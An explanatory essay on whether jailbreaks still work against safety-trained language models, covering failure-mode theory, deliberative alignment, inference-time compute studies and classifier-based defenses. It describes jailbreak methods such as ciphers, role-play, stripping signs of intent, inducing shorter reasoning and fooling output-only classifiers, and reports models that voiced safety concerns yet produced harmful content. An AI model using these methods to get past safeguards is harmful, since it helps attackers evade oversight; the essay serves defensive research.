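# Whether prompting can still coerce safety-trained AI models into harmful output

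## What a jailbreak is, and what it would mean for jailbreaks to have stopped working

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a biological weapon or an attack on a city's water supply. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A person can attempt one through the same text box everyone else uses, without access to the model's code or its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

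Users have traded jailbreaks since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and some people thought early on that the problem would go away by itself. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, described this expectation in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025): "once models got a bit smarter, they would just sort of understand the situation", and nobody could then get harmful answers out of them. Davies had not yet seen evidence that this was the main reason models were becoming harder to break. Models have improved a great deal in the year since. Whether the expectation has come true depends on how refusal works and on what people mean when they say that jailbreaks no longer work, since they mean quite different things.

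### How a model comes to refuse

A developer first pretrains a model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. The model picks up chemistry, virology and programming in the process, including parts that could help someone do harm. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse or safely redirect requests the developer prohibits. Developers can filter some dangerous material out of the pretraining text, but safety training mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place and teaches it when to withhold that knowledge. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark for misuse that bears on national security, treats a safeguard as a restriction on access to knowledge already inside the model. The restriction has to hold against hostile users without making the model useless to everyone else.

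Many later studies of why jailbreaks work build on *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper distinguishes jailbreaks from the older "adversarial examples" of machine learning, which are inputs that cause a system to make errors. A jailbreaker wants the model to correctly perform a task it should have declined. *Jailbroken* attributes the success of jailbreaks to two failure modes of safety training.

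Wei and colleagues called one cause of jailbreaks competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and on most requests these aims agree. An attacker can word a request so that they conflict. Refusing then means disobeying an instruction or producing text that pretraining made very unlikely, and the model sometimes complies instead. To check that the conflict was responsible, Wei and colleagues wrote an attack whose instructions discouraged refusal, and it succeeded on 25% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. When they inverted those instructions and kept the rest of the prompt, it succeeded on none.

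The other failure mode, mismatched generalization, occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore often read and answer a request in a form it was never trained to refuse. Greater ability can create this weakness, as Wei and colleagues found when they put harmful requests into a common text encoding and gave them to two OpenAI models. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the requests, and 91% of the outcomes were unclear. GPT-4 could read the encoding and complied with 34% of the requests.

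Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would fix neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalization. Competing objectives come from the training goal. The training method for InstructGPT, GPT-4's forerunner, explicitly penalized the model for drifting from its pretrained behavior, which built in some trade-off between safety and everything else. Mismatched generalization persists because a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

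Wei and colleagues could test commercial models only from outside, and they called their confirmation of this account indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis, and the causes of particular failures as poorly understood. The account also predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in a chain of thought before they answer. Such a model might figure out what a disguised request means, which would shrink the mismatch. Reasoning would less obviously help with competing objectives, since a model can identify a request correctly and still give too much weight to being helpful.

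Jailbreak methods changed several times between 2022 and 2024, and the models they were used on are now several generations old. Role-play came first, with users asking the model to speak as a character who had no rules. During 2023 researchers found that disguised text, such as ciphers or languages that safety training had barely covered, got past many models. They also began to automate the search for jailbreaks, sometimes by mathematical optimization and sometimes by having one language model write attacks on another. By 2024 much of the attention had moved to very long inputs and conversations that built up over many turns. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists 34 methods published from 2023 to 2025, most of which need only ordinary access to a model's inputs and outputs.

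### What counts as breaking a model

Xu and colleagues also define a jailbreak formally. The attacker starts with a harmful request P that a model M would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and submits T(P) instead. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the response, M(T(P)), fulfills the harmful intent of P. The judge compares the response with P rather than T(P) because the transformed request may hide what the attacker wanted.

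An attack success rate, the share of attempts or of harmful requests on which an attack obtains prohibited help, is only as reliable as the rule for deciding what counts as help. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not grade its accuracy. Other academic work has looked for an opening phrase of agreement, a method that Adam Gleave of the safety research group FAR.AI discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* That method now fails badly because OpenAI trains its models to answer the harmless part of a dangerous question. A question about building explosives may get a cheerful reply that lists licensed pyrotechnicians, which sounds like compliance at the start but contains nothing useful to a bomber.

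It also matters which protections the attacker faced. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates model-level protections from system-level ones. Model-level protection is the resistance trained into the model itself, which testers measure with outside filters switched off. System-level protections are those around the model: classifiers (separate models or probes that flag or block harmful material), account checks and monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise lists model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring separately. Someone who attacks a finished product usually faces both layers at once and may not know which of them produced a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the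 request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A safe answer in that case is no evidence of how Fable 5 itself would have responded.

The result of a jailbreak test also depends on how hard the attacker tried. A static attack is a fixed prompt written in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to what the model does and can succeed far more often. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3, a 2023 model, against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. Their best single attack of any kind succeeded on 84% of 32 requests, but at least one of their 28 attacks worked on each request, which raised the success rate to 100% for an attacker who could try them all. Wei and colleagues called this attacker "adaptive", although it only switches between existing attacks and doesn't invent new ones. The success rate of a fixed list of prompts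 is therefore only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability.

Jailbreaks also differ in how widely they work. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a subject area, though each study sets its own threshold. Davies reserves the term for methods that get a user through a harmful process requiring many interactions with the model, which is much more than getting one toxic remark. A narrow jailbreak works only for a few requests or in particular circumstances.

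This distinction had practical consequences in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have "liberated" it. Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that the published material did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) took the opposite view. On June 12, after learning of a different bypass found by Amazon researchers, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for all users until the end of the month. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the bypass narrow and pointed out that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

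Anthropic later added another category, the minor jailbreak, which unlocks only requests that its classifiers block out of caution and that are probably harmless. It put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to then in that category. The company has an obvious interest in the mildest label, but others can check its reason, which is that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they aim at high-risk subjects. That seems right, because an attacker with one target in mind has little use for a universal jailbreak.

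### Three claims in one sentence

"Jailbreaks no longer work" can mean that models now refuse public prompts that were famous a year or two ago. This is a claim about static attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that bears mainly on this claim, combining four public evaluations with a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A single published prompt that still reliably obtains prohibited help, unchanged, refutes the claim for any model it works on. The claim is already false for current models in general. In May 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, worked unmodified on the new model. The claim may well be true of other developers' models, but even then it is weak, because a developer can train against attacks already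 in circulation, as Anthropic apparently did with role-play in 2023, and leave the model vulnerable to new ones.

A more demanding version of the claim is that jailbreaks exist, but finding one takes more money, time or skill than likely attackers have. Testing this requires specifying an attacker and a budget. Davies measured the hours of expert work needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. One took about ten minutes and the other just over seven hours. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured the cost in dollars for four leading models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while the tests did not jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

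Someone with a likely attacker's resources could refute the claim about effort by jailbreaking the model repeatably within the stated budget. A leak would also refute it, because Davies counts the hours needed to find a jailbreak, and once somebody publishes one, everyone else only has to copy it until the developer closes the gap. A model that "held" withstood one team's methods up to a certain amount of effort. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that held, but AI Frontiers reported in August 2026 that a jailbreak had obtained cyberattack assistance from it.

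The strongest version of the claim that jailbreaks have stopped working is that no prompt can obtain dangerous help. One reproducible counterexample refutes it. No finite amount of testing can prove it, so its supporters could at most show that skilled, well-funded attackers had failed for a long time. Developers do not make this claim. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. As of December 2025, Davies and colleagues had broken every model they had tried.

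More recent figures are low but not zero. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a model's safeguards against chemical misuse break within one attempt. For two models released in November 2026, that chance is 1.4% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and 5.7% (Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon). If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance would give an attacker even odds of at least one success after about 50 tries. Attempts are surely not independent, since the chance of success varies greatly with the request and the attack, and a provider may close the attacker's account well before the fiftieth try. Still, a low success rate per attempt does not guarantee a low chance of eventual success, which is what the claim that no prompting works is about.

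The word "dangerous" also needs a definition, because without one the claim is either trivially false or impossible to refute. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. If the gain over existing tools is zero, the scoring stops there. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else would have been serious, but one that finds it today scores zero, even though the output is the same, because every scanner already detects the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed its own rating system, which also considers capability gained, scope and ease of use, according to *New framework grades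 AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). On scales like these, a prompt that gives a specialist real help with a weapon would refute the strongest claim, but one that extracts textbook chemistry would not.

All three claims can be true of a product but false of the model inside it. A company could put good classifiers around a model that anyone can coerce, and attackers would find the product very hard to break. That would be a real gain in safety, but it wouldn't support the expectation Davies described, that the model itself would recognize the user's intent and refuse. Only tests of the model without the surrounding safeguards can show whether that has happened.

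## The view that better reasoning will stop jailbreaks

Alexander Wei, the lead author of *Jailbroken*, came to think that reasoning could repair the weaknesses it described, and joined the OpenAI team behind o1, the company's first reasoning model. In the October talk *Paradigms and Robustness*, Wei (2024) argued that when a kind of system keeps breaking, developers should consider changing how it works so that "robustness almost comes for free", instead of patching it one attack at a time.

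Wei argues that an ordinary chatbot given an encoded harmful request must decode the text, follow the instructions and judge whether answering is safe, all while producing the answer. A reasoning model can do these things one after another. As a graduate student, Wei had noticed a crude version of this remedy, in which the model drafts a response, is asked whether the draft is unsafe, and refuses if it is. Wei said that this could "help a lot with most of the jailbreak attacks we see". It may help partly because the draft usually contains the harmful content in plain words, even when the request is disguised.

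The blogger Zvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, found the idea intuitive too. Most of the jailbreaks Zvi had seen in the wild would fail against a model that examined the prompt itself and checked whether it seemed to be an attempted jailbreak. On this view, jailbreaks work by disguising forbidden requests from models that have only learned what such requests look like, so they should fail against a model that works out what the user wants and recalls the rule that applies.

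Wei limited the argument to attackers who can only write prompts. People who hold a model's parameters, or who can train it further, can change the model itself, and Wei did not expect reasoning to stop them.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI turned this argument into a training method. In *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024), the company's researchers attributed jailbreaks partly to models having to respond instantly and partly to how models learn safety rules. Developers write a safety policy, use it to label answers as good or bad, and train the model on the labels, so the model never sees the policy and has to infer it from examples. According to OpenAI, this is true even of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles, because the principles are used only to produce the labels.

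Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its safety policy. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful but has seen no safety data. It gives this model safety-related prompts, each with the relevant part of the policy attached, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out the poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples. To produce the same reasoning without seeing the policy, the model has to learn both what the policy contains and how to apply it.

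The final stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model with access to the policy scores the responses, so training favors chains of thought that lead to answers the policy allows. No person writes the reasoning or the answers. A fair summary of the method is "constitutional AI + chain of thought", from Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*.

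OpenAI illustrated the method with an example in which a user asked how to pay for an adult website without being traced by the police. The user encoded the request in a simple cipher and added instructions that pushed the model to comply, so the prompt drew on both failure modes in *Jailbroken*. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, reviewed the policy, and concluded that the user was "effectively tricking me". It then refused.

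In the first published scores, an early version of OpenAI's o1 resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o, which answers without a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark that combines harmful questions with known jailbreaks. OpenAI counted only the worst tenth of a model's responses to each question. On a scale where 1 is safest, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and the early o1 scored 0.84. On jailbreaks that human testers had written, the score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. The early o1 was also more willing than GPT-4o to answer harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, which rules out the explanation that it had simply learned to refuse more.

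These results are now two years old and concern attacks that already existed. In the system card for o1, a report on the model's safety testing, OpenAI (2024) said its four jailbreak evaluations measured robustness to "known jailbreaks". As Zvi pointed out, people had essentially designed those jailbreaks against models that did not reason about a policy. The comparison with GPT-4o also changed several things at once, since o1 had different training, had learned the policy and could reason before answering.

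Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, nevertheless thought the approach "may apply to AGI [artificial general intelligence] and beyond". The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach* also reported that Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who would later target Fable 5, had already got o1 and the more powerful o1-pro to write erotica and explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. The system had at first refused.

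### Giving the same model more time

A cleaner test keeps the model the same and changes only how long it thinks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, ran this test on two early o1 models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied both inference-time compute, which is the computation a model spends while working on a response, and the attacker's resources, such as the length of an attack or the number of tries. They then measured how often the attack succeeded. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

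Most of these experiments used artificial tasks that involved no dangerous request. Policies on harmful content are ambiguous, and Zaremba and colleagues wanted to test whether a model follows a rule without having to argue about what the rule means. In one group of tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text in which the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. In another task, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word.

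Thinking time helped a great deal on these tasks. One attack on the mathematics problems filled the block with many examples of the wrong behavior. Longer versions worked better, but at any given length the success rate fell toward zero as the model thought longer. The planted instructions on web pages also stopped working in most settings. Some attacks succeeded more often at first and then less often as thinking time increased, because a model cannot return seven times the right answer until it has thought long enough to find that answer. Longer thinking also helped on most tasks against attackers who could use the model's parameters to optimize their input, although a strong enough version of that attack still succeeded.

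The result for ordinary jailbreaks was more modest. The researchers applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 prohibited requests, and resistance rose almost steadily with thinking time. They also had 40 human testers attack o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without telling the testers which level they faced. The table shows, for each level, how many attempts the testers needed on average and how often prompts that had worked at the other levels also worked there.

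| | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The extra thinking roughly doubled the testers' work. That is useful, but the effect was much weaker than on arithmetic, where rates were near zero. The averages come from only 20 successful prompts per level.

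More thinking did not help in one of the tests closest to real misuse. Zaremba and colleagues gave an automated attacker a list of harmful topics and up to 25 tries to extract relevant information with any prompts it wrote. It succeeded within a few tries at every level of thinking. They attributed this to ambiguity. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which left a question with legitimate uses that the model's policy allowed it to answer. The automated grader then compared that answer with the original harmful request and recorded a success. Recasting harmful questions as questions about the past raised one attack's success rate from less than 5% to 25%, and longer thinking did not clearly lower it.

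Zaremba and colleagues compared the model to a judge and the policy to the law. They said they were testing the judges and leaving the law to separate research. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, and some of the "successes" were surely harmless, such as a general account of how people used to get away with plagiarism. But the claim that reasoning will stop jailbreaks still fails, because longer reasoning cannot close a gap in the policy. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, an innocent-looking question that yields the prohibited help is still a jailbreak, and the attacker gets the information whether the model or the policy was at fault.

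### What OpenAI still claims

OpenAI has kept this view in its official documents. In the o1 system card of December 2024, it credited reasoning with making models better at "resisting attempts to bypass safety rules". In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 19 months later, it wrote that its reasoning models "better resist attempts to bypass safety rules".

The 2026 card also reports a test that shows the limits of this claim. OpenAI switched off the external safeguards and attacked its models over many turns, adapting its strategies to their replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, did about as well as its recent predecessors. Those predecessors include reasoning models, so the result is compatible with reasoning being better than no reasoning, but it counts against the stronger hope that each more capable reasoner will be harder to break than the last. OpenAI treats the figures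 as directional because it is still revising the test.

OpenAI reported a large gain in jailbreak resistance for GPT-6 Astra in September and linked it to new safety training techniques in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also keeps system-level protections around the model, so it evidently does not rely on reasoning alone.

### What the argument takes for granted

Better reasoning can stop jailbreaks only if the model recognizes harm, refuses when it does, and attackers can't steer its reasoning. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

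Reasoning helps most when the model has to recognize a disguised request. If an attacker hides a request in a cipher or role-play, the prompt contains everything the model needs to see through the disguise. Reasoning helps less when the harm depends on facts outside the conversation. A toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same question, and the model can't tell them apart by thinking about the words. Wei conceded part of this in 2024, saying that where a policy is ambiguous on an edge case, "sometimes you just need more feedback". Zaremba and colleagues added that a policy must exist, the model must know it, and the model must be able to tell instructions from other material in its input. Their experiments showed that thinking time helps a model meet a further requirement, applying a policy to unfamiliar cases, but did not address the other three.

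A model must also apply its reasoning to safety. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), an early outside study of o1, found that attending to safety guidelines made the model safer, but that it did not reason about safety on every request.

Recognizing harm does not by itself make a model refuse. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Millière argues that safety training only reinforces "shallow behavioral dispositions", and that many jailbreaks work by setting one norm against another, much like the competing objectives in *Jailbroken*. Millière argues that people generally resist similar pressure from con artists better because they can stop and weigh their obligations. To do the same, a model would have to notice the conflict even in an unfamiliar setting, judge how much each norm matters there, resolve the conflict on principle, and act on its conclusion.

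Millière found that reasoning often failed to stop jailbreaks of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its chain of thought sometimes included a safety concern, but its answer still contained the harmful content. R1 was an early reasoning model trained to reason largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Its failures are good evidence that skill at reasoning does not automatically lead a model to refuse, but weaker evidence about models trained to reason about a safety policy. Still, The Decoder described much the same behavior in o1-pro, which rejected a prompt by citing its guidelines and then produced the content under pressure from Pliny.

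Zvi thinks deliberative alignment works well on an AI that already has the right aims but makes mistakes in applying written rules. If the AI's aims are wrong, the method "only helps it to do the wrong thing". Zvi was worried about much larger dangers than jailbreaks, but the point also applies to jailbreaks and has some experimental support. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra thinking adds more robustness to models that are already robust. If so, reasoning would amplify the resistance that training has produced but could not make up for a lack of it.

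The last assumption, that attackers cannot steer the reasoning, looks the weakest. A model writes its chain of thought after reading the attacker's prompt, so the attacker has some influence over it. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker could sometimes induce a model to think less, which brought back the weaknesses that thinking had removed. The smaller o1-mini was much more susceptible to this than o1-preview. A provider can at least watch for suspiciously short reasoning. More thinking helped on average, but there were exceptions that an attacker could exploit. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in the typical case, apparently because it had become stuck in unproductive loops.

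The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on keeping it hidden from attackers. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that smaller open models also became more robust when they thought for longer. But when they dropped the assumption that attackers can't see the intermediate steps, more thinking consistently made the models less robust. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full chain of thought.

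A model's written reasoning may not decide its answer at all. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites a growing body of research finding that a model's chain of thought need not reflect the computation that produced its answer. OpenAI called whether it does an open question in the o1 system card. If it doesn't, a model could write a sound argument for refusing while the same shallow habits as before determine what it does.

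## The view that added safeguards make jailbreaks rare and expensive

Developers who surround a model with other protections can accept that the model's own reasoning will sometimes fail. They argue that a jailbreak does little damage if it unlocks only a few requests, takes a lot of work to find, and stops working soon after someone uses it. When Anthropic defended its safeguards for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It aimed to make those very expensive, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and quickly detect and stop successful attacks. This strategy is usually called defense in depth.

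The strategy depends on serious harm taking many steps. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so frequent refusals and bans would hinder them even if a few answers got through. OpenAI also says that useful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the effort of finding a separate jailbreak for each turn would grow exponentially.

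Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this idea with rough numbers for a hypothetical attacker who needs a detailed answer at each of N steps and has a 60% chance of getting each one. The attacker's chance of success is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, but they probably aren't, because a jailbreak that works on one step is likely to work on the next. An attacker can also retry the steps that fail. A universal jailbreak would remove most of the benefit of having many steps, which is why Anthropic's researchers worry much more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones.

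Safeguards may also be worth having even if they only delay misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, which makes it increasingly hard to ensure that every such model has protections. Strong defenses on the leading models can still delay when criminals get cheap access to a new ability. Governments and defenders can use this delay, which some call an "adaptation buffer", to prepare.

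### How the layers work

The first layer is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. Separate classifiers then check the user's request, the model's answer, or both. Probes are classifiers that use less compute and read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Extra layers help most when they miss different attacks, so OpenAI trained GPT-5.6's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers.

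Other safeguards monitor accounts over time. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI can run a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. It may then restrict the account, ask the user to apply for verified access, or ban the user. OpenAI also made GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

This kind of monitoring requires data that some customers would rather not share. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5, and admitted that this hurt it with customers. By September, the company was offering businesses an alternative that it says still lets it police misuse and protects them just as well as keeping no data would, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

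The last layer is repairing the safeguards after someone finds a jailbreak. After Amazon researchers found the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Developers can only repair jailbreaks they know about. Researchers usually report what they find, but criminals won't, so repair against criminals depends on how well the developer monitors for misuse.

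### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic has published more about its Constitutional Classifiers than most developers have about any of their filters. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what content is allowed. The version for chemical weapons lets the model explain high-school chemistry but not help anyone purify restricted chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into training data using a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but was not trained to refuse. This model wrote requests covering every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added ordinary harmless requests so that the classifiers would learn not to block them. To cover a new subject, Anthropic can edit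 the rules and generate new data.

One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer while the model is writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The classifier learns to make these estimates from partial answers, each labeled by whether the complete answer is harmful.

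Anthropic tested an early version of this system against human attackers and a later version against automated attacks. The two versions behaved very differently, though people often conflate the results.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the early version that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated over two months, and Sharma and colleagues estimated that they spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unprotected model. None of the 113 reports submitted answered all ten questions. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unprotected model would give, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports. A software bug that let through up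 to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer made one report appear to contain a universal jailbreak.

This version also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Stopping attackers is much easier with a filter that refuses so many requests, so the result showed that the idea could work but not that it was commercially viable.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Participants found such gaps, submitting nine reports with answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these answers were less useful than their scores implied, because participants had got high marks by asking vaguer questions or drawing out very long answers. They may be right,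 but that would mean the grading was too crude to measure how much dangerous help got past the safeguards.

The later version refused far fewer harmless requests. In automated tests on chemical weapons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also increased computation by 23.7%. The test attacks did not adapt to the defenses, though some used methods that the researchers had kept out of the training data.

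In February 2025, Anthropic put Claude 3.5 Sonnet online with added safeguards and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people got past at least one question and together spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

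The attackers had two advantages they would not have had against a real product. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a would-be poisoner could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. The demo therefore showed that a few thousand hours of work could break classifiers that were not being updated, but it did not test whether Anthropic could have repaired them in time.

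### Cheaper filters in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's replacement for this system. (This is Jerry Wei, not the Alexander Wei who wrote *Jailbroken*.) The original output classifier never saw the request, so attackers could get the model to write an answer that looked harmless without the question. Two of these attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, but the gap between those two figures suggested that attackers could find others that reduced accuracy less.

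The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. It was more robust but took 50% more computation to run. To reduce this, they added a lighter classifier that screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. The researchers could make the lighter classifier very sensitive because a false alarm from it wastes a little computation but doesn't cause a refusal.

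In the final version, a linear probe does this first screening. At each token, the probe multiplies the activations from all the model's layers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, this would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

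A single odd token can make the probe's score spike, so the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time. Many harmful answers also begin harmlessly, so in training they gave more weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm, to avoid penalizing it for rating a harmless opening as harmless. When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines its score with that of a larger classifier, at weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The two together caught more attacks than either did alone, apparently because they make different mistakes.

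The table shows how each change affected the results. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the protected model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The first row gives results for a newer build of the 2025 design.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
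|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest gain. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, but that is measured against the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Compared with the newer build in the table, the drop is about a third.

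The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the first one in the table, the same number of attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Even this estimate assumes that attempts are independent. The target questions and the rewards also changed between tests. The final system is probably more robust, but one vulnerability is too little data to tell by how much.

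None of the paid attackers found a universal jailbreak of the final system. They found none for the two-stage system in the third row either, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the program found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty program that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about what better-equipped attackers could do.

### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6

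OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. When it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it added activation classifiers to the two larger models, Sol and Terra. If a model's activations suggest that it is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. A two-tier monitor also scans every conversation. A fast classifier checks only whether the subject is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policy, assesses whether the answer is too dangerous to show.

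On a test set that OpenAI deliberately made difficult, the monitor caught 94.8% of high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. Missing about one in five hard cybersecurity cases would be alarming if the monitor were the only protection. The misses matter less when an attack needs hundreds of turns, because the account may be under review before the attacker finishes. This doesn't hold if the attacker has found a method that the monitor misses every time.

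OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested them on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol normally scores 83.6%. The best one barely reduced Sol's skill, as the model still scored 83.0% with blocking switched off. With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded on 10% of tasks. The rate fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

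That zero applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about and had worked to stop. Four private testing companies also attacked the system for over a month, knowing more about the safeguards than a real attacker would. OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch. But UK government testers found new universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of their testing.

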